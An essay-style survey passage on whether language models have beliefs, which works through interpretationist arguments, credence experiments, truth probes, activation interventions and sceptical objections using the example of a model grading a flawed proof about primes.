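Saying that the model has a "quasi-belief" leaves open whether it also has a real belief, but it is easy to add "only", which denies that it does and needs a separate argument. By Chalmers's definition, the mathematician also quasi-believes that the proof is wrong, because her behaviour is interpretable in the same way. Bay Area Science's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the notice for a lecture by Chalmers in May 2026, describes language models as "at least" quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, which allows that they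 may also be agents with real beliefs.

DeVita objects that quasi-beliefs give explanations that are psychological in name only, and may lead people to overlook states of a different kind in the model. The objection is fair against anyone who offers a quasi-belief as the mechanism behind a verdict, but it has less force against someone who uses the quasi-belief to predict what the model will say about 18. DeVita's replacement for belief, a "B-state", is an answer drawn from the model's store of information, together with a certainty between 0 and 1. Someone would still have to find out whether that certainty predicts anything else the model does.

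### The case for the full vocabulary

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with understanding, beliefs, desires and knowledge, and they see no need for a prefix. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and add assumptions about how mental capacities are connected. Applied to the proof, the argument might begin with a user who sees the model find the fault in line 2. The model must have understood the line to find the fault, and it must have some beliefs about numbers to understand the line. Cappelen and Dever deny that people who talk this way are speaking loosely or pretending. They also say that their argument does not presuppose functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, so they reach the same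 conclusion about language models as the interpretationist without relying on that kind of theory.

Cappelen and Dever also accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The "Just an X" fallacy is to infer "the model just predicts text" from "the model predicts text". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might claim that text prediction explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that this concedes the point if "everything" includes understanding questions and changing one's mind, and assumes the conclusion if it doesn't. But a sceptic can avoid both problems by describing what needs explaining in neutral terms, such as the 198 printed answers, and asking whether beliefs add anything. The better reply is that attributing beliefs to the model makes it easier to describe those answers and predict further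 ones.

The "Performance–Existence" fallacy is to take poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children say bizarre things and adults reason badly, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. A model that passes the proof about 12 may likewise have a false belief. For an interpretationist, unpredictable behaviour counts against belief, but error alone does not. If a model always takes 12 for a prime, an observer can predict its mistakes. If it passes the proof on a random half of its runs, attributing a belief about line 2 to it doesn't help the observer predict what it will do.

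Cappelen and Dever's starting point is weaker. "The model found the fault" already describes what happened in mental terms, and a doubter will say that she only saw the model print a sentence. People also say that Lean found an error. Persuading the doubter requires evidence that she can describe without the disputed words.

### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder provide such evidence. They tested whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, is enough to predict its answers to many questions about the same case.

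They used three domains, with 500 cases in each and one yes-or-no unknown per case. In the first, the model saw a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read descriptions of two conditions in a social science experiment, and the unknown was whether the first condition would produce a higher average outcome than the second.

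For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs. Three were judgements of likelihood: a probability, a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were two-way decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening the patient. The other 12 consisted of the same four decisions framed in three ways:

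- act if the probability is at least t;
- accept a bet that wins r points if the answer is yes and loses 1 point if it is no;
- decide on the assumption that a missed case costs r times as much as a false alarm.

These match when t = 1/(r + 1). With credence z in a yes, the bet has an expected gain of rz − (1 − z), which is positive exactly when z is greater than 1/(r + 1). Comparing expected losses gives the same inequality. Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. For a proof, r = 9 would mean that passing a bad proof is nine times as bad as sending back a good one. A grader should then reject any proof that it thinks has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

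The hidden number z lies between 0 and 1, and the statistical model assumes that once z is fixed, the 16 outputs vary independently. This means that z has to account for everything that ties them together. It also needs a simple relation to each output. If any relation were allowed, one real number could encode arbitrary behaviour in its digits, and the test would be empty. For two-way decisions, Smolin and Wilder use an equation that for the proof reads

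logit Pr(reject) = a + b·logit(z).

The logit of a probability z is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(z/(1 − z)). The constant a shifts the model towards or away from rejecting, and b, which must be positive, sets how strongly the decision depends on z.

Suppose a model's credence that the proof is wrong is z = 0.9, which gives odds of 9 to 1. With a = 0, the odds of rejecting the proof are 9 to the power b. If b = 2, they are 81 to 1, so the chance of rejection is 99%. If b = 0.3, they are about 1.9 to 1, so the chance is 66%.

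| Credence that the proof is wrong | Chance of rejection if b = 0.3 | Chance of rejection if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 99% |

The steep curve looks more like belief because the decision depends on what the model takes to be true. A perfectly consistent agent would always reject above some threshold and never below it. With b = 0.3, a model that is nearly sure the proof is good still rejects it a third of the time. An observer also learns more from each answer when the curve is steep. A rejection is 81 times as likely at z = 0.9 as at z = 0.1 when b = 2, but less than twice as likely when b = 0.3.

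A high rejection rate does not show the same thing. The program that prints "incorrect" for every input has a very large a and a b near zero. A cautious teacher may have a steep curve with a different threshold. With b = 2 and a = −4.4, she rejects half the time at z = 0.9 and hardly ever at z = 0.5.

### What the number predicted

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the curves on one set of cases. For each new case, they estimated z from some of the outputs and predicted the rest. In one analysis they used the three likelihood judgements to predict the 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse. They measured success mainly with the concordance index, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

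The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse, and scores broadly rose with general capability. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves hardly improved the predictions. In the strongest models, the decisions carried little information about the true answer beyond what z contained.

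A harder test was to predict answers to a type of question the observer had never seen. Smolin and Wilder modelled the chance of acting as depending on how far z exceeds the threshold implied by the prompt, with the same two constants for all framings. They fitted the equation on two framings and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and finally predicted cases where both the framing and the domain were new. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than when the observer had seen the same type of question before. The success with the strongest models is good evidence for the interpretationist, because an observer who had only memorised how a model answers betting questions would have no reason to expect to predict its answers to questions about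 costs or thresholds.

The strongest models also came closest to acting at the threshold the instructions set. Weaker ones often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction about probabilities. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, since it could reflect risk aversion. They suggest that even some weaker models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities.

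Dennett warned that language forces people to state their convictions more precisely than they hold them, like a customer who orders baked beans and has to say how many. Smolin and Wilder ask a model how sure it is, but they treat the probability it states as an imperfect measurement of z rather than as the belief itself, and then check how good a measurement it is. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

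In a further experiment, two models wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain and gave five probability estimates after each piece. About half the variation in the estimates for a case was associated with which piece of reasoning preceded them. The belief can therefore differ between instances of the same model.

All of the cases were single decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, and none was a proof. "The proof is wrong" does not fit that format well, because it can mean that the argument fails or that the conclusion is false. For the divisor 10, a good checker should have a high credence in the first and a low credence in the second, so it would need two numbers. The patient's profile also leaves it uncertain whether they have kidney disease, whereas anyone can settle the claim about 12 by trying n = 6. A strong model might put z near 1 for every flawed proof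 this short, which would make the shape of the curve hard to see. A test with proofs would need some that leave the model unsure.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

### ELIZA, thermostats and risk calculators

Interpretationism can seem to attribute beliefs to too many things. Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon raises the same concern about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and answered from a script. One could say that ELIZA had a quasi-desire to know more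 about its user, but Congdon thinks it differs from a language model in kind, not just in degree.

The usual reply is that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute this requirement to interpretationists like Dennett. ELIZA does badly by this standard. From its script, we can predict both that it will ask questions and how it will word them. If it wanted to know more about the user, we would expect it to make some use of what it learned, but it did little more than repeat it. Changing 12 to 7 in the proof gives us no reason to expect a different answer from ELIZA.

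*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes the requirement more precise. An animal looks for food in many different ways, set off by different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The description "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide it" covers them all. A thermostat fails the requirement because one mechanism already explains everything it does. A language model's answers about 12, 18 and 102, its bet on the proof and its decision about marks can all look different as text. The model meets the requirement if a belief about primes predicts them all and no simpler description does.

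A harder case is a risk calculator, such as a spreadsheet that works out the probability of kidney disease from a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, then answers all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's questions by comparing that probability with the right threshold. It would score almost perfectly in the medical domain, with a steeper curve than any language model's, so high scores in one domain cannot be enough to show belief. An interpretationist can reply that the formula describes the spreadsheet better than a belief does, and that the spreadsheet can do nothing with Werewolf. The strong models applied the same pattern to all three domains, and nobody has a short formula for what they do. But a larger program could combine a thousand such calculators, and interpretationism does not specify how many the program would need before it had beliefs.

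Congdon also argues that a belief is of limited use if one prompt can reverse it. A model told to play a villain will express the villain's opinions, which Congdon takes as a sign of prediction tied to context. Chalmers replies that a consistent core is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if the model lacks them in areas where it is unstable. Some apparent reversals also disappear under a better interpretation. If a user asks the model to play a student who trusts line 2, the model will accept the proof about 12. If she then asks it to make the student's mistake easy for a marker to spot, and it puts the mistake in line 2, the best explanation is still that it takes line 2 to be false. Smolin and Wilder varied how they framed the decision but not the character the model played, so their results do not show how often a reversal can be explained this way.

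Dennett can accept that a thermostat, a thousand calculators and a language model differ only in how much of their behaviour we could predict by attributing beliefs to them, and how efficiently. Congdon thinks the difference is one of kind. If so, we will not find it in the systems' answers, because two systems could give the same answers and work quite differently inside.

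## Belief as an internal state that guides the answer

Two checkers can give the same answers about the proof for every divisor from 2 to 100. One looks up its answers in a table that someone typed in, with a separate entry for each question. The other factorises the divisor, stores a 1 if the rule in line 2 fails for it and a 0 if the rule holds, and uses that digit in every later step. If an engineer changes the digit for 12 from 1 to 0, the second checker passes the proof, gives it full marks and applies the rule to 12 in the next problem. To make the first checker do the same, she would have to change each of the relevant table entries separately, because nothing connects them.

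Representationalism is the view that having a belief means having an internal state of the right kind. Friedman and Duede (2026) say in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the state must carry information, have content that can be true or false, be able to have effects, and play a certain role in the system. On this view, the stored digit is a candidate for the belief that line 2 fails for 12, and the table contains no such candidate. An interpretationist may reply that the two checkers differ over 101, which is not in the table. But someone can always make the table longer than the test. And when we say that a mathematician rejected the proof because she believed line 2 was false, we seem to name a cause, and we can point to such a cause in the checker with the stored digit.

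Nobody built such a digit into a language model, so researchers have to find out whether training produced something similar. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for an internal representation of truth, where the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to work out what to write. They thought behaviour would be a poor guide, partly because a model cannot collect its winnings from a bet. Smolin and Wilder's later success with hypothetical bets weakens that argument. Herrmann and Levinstein's other reason for looking inside the model still holds. Researchers can inspect every number in a network, alter it and run the same prompt again, which nobody can do with a person.

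### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that uses a model's internal numbers to predict a property of the text the model is processing. A researcher can build a linear probe for truth as follows.

1. She writes many statements whose truth she knows, such as "7 is prime" and "9 is prime".
2. She gives each statement to the model and records its activations, the thousands of numbers that the network computes at a chosen layer for the last token.
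3. She labels each set of activations "true" or "false".
4. She fits one weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is above a threshold for true statements and below it for false ones.
5. She tests the probe on statements that she did not use for fitting.

Suppose the model had only two activations, a and b, and the fitted sum was 2a − b with a threshold of 0.5. If "7 is prime" gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the sum is 1.6, so the probe outputs "true". If line 2 gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the sum is −0.1, so it outputs "false". The probe receives only the two numbers, not the sentence. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true statements tend to lie further along it than false ones.

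A direction of this kind could at most reflect the model's current judgement. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a network's activations encode currently active attitudes, while its weights encode standing ones, such as a lasting belief that line 2 needs a prime.

### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

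Accuracy requires that what the probe decodes be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well. In our example, the probe should decode "12 divides 36" as true, and "12 is prime" and line 2 as false. With divisor 10, it should decode the conclusion as true and line 2 as false. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model could have been trained on misleading text, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. We can test accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes many of the questions on which we would most like to know what a model thinks.

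The decoded beliefs must fit together to be coherent. If the probe gives "line 2 is true" a low score, it should give "line 2 is false" a high one, and rewording line 2 should barely change the scores. The same probe should work on combinations such as "12 divides 36 and 12 does not divide 6". A researcher can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but a coherent believer should not be confident of both the conjecture and its negation.

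Uniformity means that one method of decoding works for many subjects. A probe fitted to sentences about cities should also decode line 2 as false. If the direction reversed between cities and numbers, that would count as two methods. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement because it mainly makes the representation useful to researchers, who could then read a model's beliefs on subjects where they do not know the answer. They say a model that tracks truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. So a failure of uniformity is weak evidence against the claim that the model believes line 2 is false, though it makes that claim harder to check.

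Finally, the model has to use the representation as one would use a belief. The state that stands for "line 2 is false" should help produce the objection to line 2, the low mark and the refusal to write n = 12k in a later problem. This condition is closest to what made the stored digit look like a belief, and it is the hardest to test. A researcher can test whether a network uses its representation of a plural noun by changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular and checking whether "is" becomes more likely than "are". A belief has no single effect of that kind, because what someone does with it depends on what else they believe and want.

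### What a "true" reading may have picked up

A probe can be accurate on its test statements by detecting a property that merely correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include whether a statement is both true and easy to check online, and whether it is both true and believed by most Westerners. On a list of statements about capital cities, a probe that detected either property would give the same labels as one that detected truth.

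Such a mismatch appeared in early work. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data had no sentences with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would give about 50% if half the sentences were true. Burns and colleagues' (2022) method, which looked for coherence instead of using labels, also failed on negated sentences.

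Friedman and Duede report that later work by Marks and Tegmark (2024) and Bao and colleagues (2025) overcame many of these problems. Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear structure for truth in sufficiently large models, and it carried over from one set of statements to another. Bürger and colleagues concluded that models have two relevant directions. One separates true from false statements in general, including on new topics, while the other also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

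Two directions could explain the earlier failure. Call the general one g and the polarity-sensitive one s. In an idealised case, measuring from the midpoint between true and false, true affirmative sentences lie at g + s and true negated ones at g − s. A probe fitted only to affirmative sentences scores everything along g + s. To get the score of a true negated sentence, we multiply the matching entries of the two lists of numbers and add up the results:

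(g − s)·(g + s) = |g|² − |s|².

If g and s are equally long, the score is zero, and the probe does no better than chance. A probe fitted to both kinds of sentence can use g alone.

Friedman and Duede still see no consensus on whether language models have beliefs. They think Marks and Tegmark's results suggest a representation that meets the conditions of accuracy and uniformity, but they cite Goldstein and Levinstein's argument that the evidence on whether models use such representations is unclear.

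A probe that handles negation correctly may still track something other than truth, such as how familiar a statement sounds. Line 2 would be a useful test because it differs from a textbook theorem only by leaving out "prime", so a probe that had learned to detect familiar-sounding mathematics might wrongly label it true. Researchers could pair it with truths that hardly anyone has written down, such as "12 divides 1,308". A probe for truth should classify both correctly, while a probe for what people commonly say should get line 2 wrong and have little basis for classifying the statement about 1,308.

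### Changing the state and watching the answer

Even a perfect probe shows only that the network contains the information. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow knows nothing about it. A network could similarly contain the information that line 2 is false in a form that has no effect on its verdict. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output.

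In the best-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello, then used probes to decode the board from its activations. One probe detected whether square e4 held a black tile. Chalmers describes the further step of changing the activations to represent a white tile on e4. The network's moves then suited a white tile better than a black one. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than the probe's success alone, because changing a pattern that only happened to accompany black tiles would not be expected to change the moves in the right way.

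Marks and Tegmark ran a similar test for truth. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false, shifted its activations along their candidate direction, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" before and after. If the shift regularly makes the answers worse, that is evidence that the model was using the direction.

A changed verdict on the proof would not be enough to show that an experimenter had changed the model's belief about line 2, because she might have changed only its tendency to say "incorrect". If she has changed the belief, the model should also stop objecting to that line, give a higher mark, and accept the proof for 18. If she has instead made it represent 12 as prime, its verdict on 12 should change but its verdict on 18 should not. McCarthy distinguished these two false beliefs by asking further questions, and an intervention could produce each of them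 deliberately.

Interventions can also show that a state is less like a belief than it first appears. Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continued with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then put back the original activations one place at a time to see which ones restored the answer. Apart from activations at the end of the network, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. Retraining that layer can make the model put the tower in Rome, and its advice to people who want to see the tower is then to fly there.

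Chalmers cites later work that found this apparent change of belief fragile. The prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "The Eiffel Tower", though someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would give that answer too. The method also seems to affect particular words more than the ideas behind them, since the model handles "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately. The altered state guides some answers, so it partly meets the condition of use, but it does badly on coherence.

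### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers calls the wider project propositional interpretability. It aims to explain a system in terms of its propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief and desire towards something that can be true or false. This requires identifying both the proposition a network represents and its attitude towards that proposition. A network in which the concepts "12" and "prime" are both active might be representing that 12 is prime or that it is not. If it represents that 12 is prime, it might believe this, be supposing it for the sake of argument, or be representing it because a user has asked for a proof containing that mistake.

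The goal Chalmers sets is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes, worked out from its internal states. For our proof, part of the log might read:

- Goal: decide whether the proof is correct.
- Judgement (credence 0.99): 12 is not prime.
- Judgement (credence 0.97): line 2 is false.
- Action: write "incorrect".

A fuller log would link each judgement to its reasons and to the mechanism that produced it. No log could include every belief, since anyone who believes that line 2 is false arguably also believes "line 2 is false or it is raining", and so on endlessly. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to active judgements or the most significant ones.

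The idea adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, wants and means. Researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network, but they lack a complete theory of how to get from those facts to attitudes. Most existing theories rely on information (what a state correlates with) or use (what it brings about). Chalmers notes that neither seems sufficient alone. Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use.

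Current tools also fall well short of a log. An ordinary probe tests for one proposition chosen in advance by the researcher. Feng and colleagues (2024) went somewhat further, using probes that detect names and countries separately and another that detects which name goes with which country. Together, these can yield "Greg lives in Italy". A similar set might find "12 divides 36" without a probe trained for that sentence. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features, do not require a list of concepts in advance. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reports that one found over 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Chalmers says such features rarely capture whole propositional attitudes. He expects the programme to take decades.

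### Words the model is ready to say

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, finds concepts that a model could put into words but has not written. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chances of producing each token, at that point or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction for every token. The lens uses these directions to rank the words that the model is generally disposed to say when its activations are in a given state. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can capture.

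The words on the list need not be in the prompt or the reply. In one experiment, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The lens also showed a model detecting a bug in code it was reading. Silently checking whether 36 is a multiple of 12 is a similar task, so the lens might reveal part of a check that the written reasoning leaves out.

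When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They also swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". This result is not surprising, since they had defined the directions by their effect on words. Their comparison between two parts of each concept's representation is more informative. One part lay inside the J-space and made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance, and the other was the remainder. Changing the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for a change of the same size to the remainder.

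These results are good evidence that some internal states guide what a model reports, but they do not yet show that the model believes line 2 is false. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could show "prime" and "wrong", but not which line is wrong or whether the model takes 12 to be prime. The model may also be using a concept when the word for it does not appear in the lens. In one test, the model continued a passage with an adjective, as the grammar required, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked what part of speech would come next. According to Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, the model could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when researchers prevented it from using the J-space. If "12 is not prime" is such a fact, it could guide the verdict without appearing in the lens.

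### Believing line 2 or just going along with it

Friedman and Duede argue that methods like these cannot identify beliefs without evidence from behaviour. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A teacher who thinks line 2 is false may still accept it for an afternoon because the exam board has told her to mark by the textbook. Her acceptance guides her marks, applies to many scripts and is fairly consistent, so it could largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

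According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with the practical stakes. To find out which a model has, we would need to vary both the evidence and the practical context. If the model uses line 2 only when the prompt says to follow the textbook, and abandons it when a bridge depends on the result, its attitude looks like acceptance. If it keeps using line 2 until someone shows it the counterexample n = 6, its attitude looks more like belief. A set of labelled true and false sentences contains no such variation.

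They also warn that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. In the Othello work, probes gave very different results depending on whether the researchers described squares by the colour of the piece or by whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was.

This is a strong objection to attributing a belief on the basis of a probe alone. But it does not show that behaviour alone is enough, since the checker with the table could reproduce any answers that someone had entered in advance. Probes and behaviour are more useful together. In the textbook case, where two tables of beliefs fitted the model's replies equally well, a researcher could run a well-tested probe while changing the stakes. If the model passed the proof but the probe kept giving "false" for line 2, that would support the table in which the model still believes line 2 is false and is only grading as instructed.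 Friedman and Duede think that designing the data for such a test would be a research project.

### Measuring how sure a model is

One can believe that line 2 is false and be 70% or 99% sure of it. Researchers often report a model's credence as a number, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make three claims about this. The first is that when researchers say a model is 90% confident, they generally mean it literally, not just as shorthand for a token probability or a conveniently calibrated number. Keeling and Street's evidence is that those researchers distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that merely imitates a well-calibrated person.

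The second claim is that models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Probes show that activations contain information about truth, but a state could contain this information without being a belief. For example, it could be a desire, if the model's desires happened to match the facts. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as credences do. The third claim is that even if models have credences, the ways of measuring them may be unreliable.

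The simplest way to measure the model's credence is to ask, "How confident are you that line 2 is false?" The model might answer "95%" on one run and "90%" on another, because a program picks each token partly by chance. No single answer can therefore be relied on to match the credence. This is less of a problem if a researcher treats the stated number as one imperfect measurement among several, as Smolin and Wilder do.

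Another way is to ask for a verdict 100 times and count. If the model answers "incorrect" 88 times, its credence is supposed to be about 0.88. The trouble is that the count depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The network gives each token k a score xₖ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities using

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose that "correct" and "incorrect" are the only options and that "incorrect" scores 2 points higher. Its probability is 88% at T = 1, but 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. The network and the proof are the same each time, so these cannot all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using T = 1, which is typically the setting in training, and sampling from the full range of tokens. They still see no account of why the frequency of an answer should match the strength of a belief.

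The remaining method is to measure the probability of the next token directly, which avoids repeated runs. This has to be done before the model writes its reasoning, because once the text contains "so line 2 fails", the word "incorrect" is likely to follow however unsure the model was at the start. A token's probability also differs from the model's confidence in a proposition, since the model can agree by writing "Yes", "Sure" or "Indeed", or write something that neither agrees nor disagrees.

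Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to bridge this gap, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. For a statement p, they consider the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, as(p), and of all those that disagree, ds(p). The credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If p is "line 2 is false", and the model assigns a probability of 63% to agreeing with p, 7% to disagreeing and 30% to everything else, its credence in p is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.07) = 0.9.

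Keeling and Street reject a formula of this form because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to p, and because equivalent questions can produce different probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies so that they can ask whether a model's hedging matches its credence. That is a reasonable choice for a definition, but it does not show that the resulting number measures anything that guides the model's behaviour.

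The objection about wording is more serious. Suppose the formula gives 0.9 for "line 2 is false" and 0.4 for "line 2 is true". Keeling and Street would take this as a sign that the measurement is faulty. Hofweber and colleagues can take it as a sign that the model is irrational, because their definition doesn't require the two numbers to add up to 1, though they do argue that the numbers should. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared differences between each credence and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If line 2 is false, credences of 0.9 and 0.4 score 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, while 0.75 and 0.25 score 0.125. If line 2 is true, the scores are 1.17 and 1.125. The second pair is more accurate either way, so a system that aims at the truth has a reason to prefer it.

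Hofweber and colleagues argue that not every language model has that aim. They hold that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a state that only helps to predict text is defective if it predicts badly. A network trained only to continue students' homework may predict the text perfectly by repeating line 2. They argue that further training that rewards true answers can make truth the standard for a model's internal states, and so make those states beliefs. They admit that human raters reward what they think is true, which may differ from what is true. In mathematics, developers could narrow that gap by having Lean check formal proofs.

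The formula also assumes that the model's answers are honest, and Hofweber and colleagues say it will not work for a model that can lie. Token probabilities also can't show whether 0.9 and 0.4 differ because the model's credences are incoherent or because the probabilities measure them poorly. To investigate, one could find an internal state whose strength varies with the model's confidence in line 2, then raise and lower it. If the answers to both questions, the mark and the accepted bets all changed together, the state would be a much better candidate for the model's credence than either number.

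## The case for withholding the words

Even if researchers found an internal state that changed the model's answers, marks and bets together, some philosophers would refuse to call it a belief. One objection is that the model cannot check its words against the world. Other objections concern what its sentences mean, which concepts it has learned, and whether it feels anything.

### Asking which words come next

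Murray Shanahan, who works on cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, argues that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, at the level of the model's operation, asking which words are likely to come next, rather than who that person was. The likely words depend on the statistics of a vast body of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, as are "little star" after "Twinkle, twinkle" and "the Shire" after a sentence about where Frodo went once the ring was gone. The first answer is a fact, the second completes a nursery rhyme and the third is true only in a novel, but the network produces all three in the same way.

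On this account, a network given the proof about 12 computes which words would probably follow it. After training on human ratings, it computes which likely words the raters would also approve of. In both cases, it predicts words without assessing whether the proof is sound. Knowing that "prime" tends to follow "line 2 fails because 12 is not" is different from knowing that 12 is not prime, and Shanahan thinks people who say the network believes line 2 is false have confused the two.

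He does not mind the words in casual use. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, and nobody takes them literally. He worries that chatbots are so convincing that users forget they are speaking loosely. He holds that a system can have beliefs in the full sense only if it can adjust them in the light of evidence from the world. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map or argue it out with a friend. A bare network can do neither, and it contains knowledge only in the way an encyclopaedia does.

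The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein reject both parts of this argument. Against the point about "mere prediction", they argue that what training rewards does not settle how the trained network gets its results. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals to reproduce, yet it produced animals with beliefs. Suppose a text contains our proof with 221 in place of 12, followed by the comments of a careful marker. Her comments depend on whether 221 is prime. It is not, though it looks it, since 221 = 13·17. A network that has never seen this version will predict her comments best if it can find the factors, so predicting words well sometimes requires answering a question about numbers. This does not show that any given model works that way. But Shanahan's claim that a network's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to truth is too strong. The Othello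 network learned from sequences of moves, and its activations still tracked the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that a system needs its own senses to represent things. This is easiest to accept in mathematics, since nobody has seen or touched the number 12 and a mathematician can find n = 6 with her eyes shut. Shanahan makes a similar concession about reasoning. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean, so a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection to saying that it reasons. His doubt is whether a network's computations mirror the logical steps. A theorem prover's do, which is why we trust it, but we would have to examine a network's internal workings to find out whether its computations do too.

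### What running code adds

Shanahan accepts that "belief" fits better as a system gains ways of checking what it says. He finds the word a little less misleading for a chatbot that consults outside sources, and less problematic for a system that guesses about a picture, checks its guesses and retrains itself to avoid the mistakes. For robots, he thinks the fit depends on the details. In SayCan, a robot system he discusses, a language model suggests steps for a job such as clearing up a spill, and a separate module works out which ones the robot can carry out at that moment. He considers this use of language too narrow to compare with ours.

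A model that checks proofs can use tools even though it has no body. Suppose the model first accepts the proof about 12, then writes a short program that tests every n from 1 to 100. The program finds eight counterexamples, from 6 to 90, and the model changes its verdict. The program's result depends on arithmetic, not on which words usually follow which, and it could have contradicted anything the model had written. For claims about divisibility, such a test provides much of what Shanahan asks for.

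With 10 in the proof, the conclusion is true, so the same program finds nothing and the model has to test line 2 separately. A formal checker such as Lean can confirm a proof that the conclusion holds for every n, which no amount of testing could establish. Neither tool can check whether the model has translated the lines correctly.

Shanahan would say that any belief here belongs to the whole system, and that the network inside it is still just a predictor. That seems right, but it gives little reason to stop saying that an assistant thinks or believes something. A user who says "it thinks the proof is wrong" usually means the whole assistant, just as we attribute a mathematician's beliefs to her and not to one part of her brain.

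### Playing along with a chatbot
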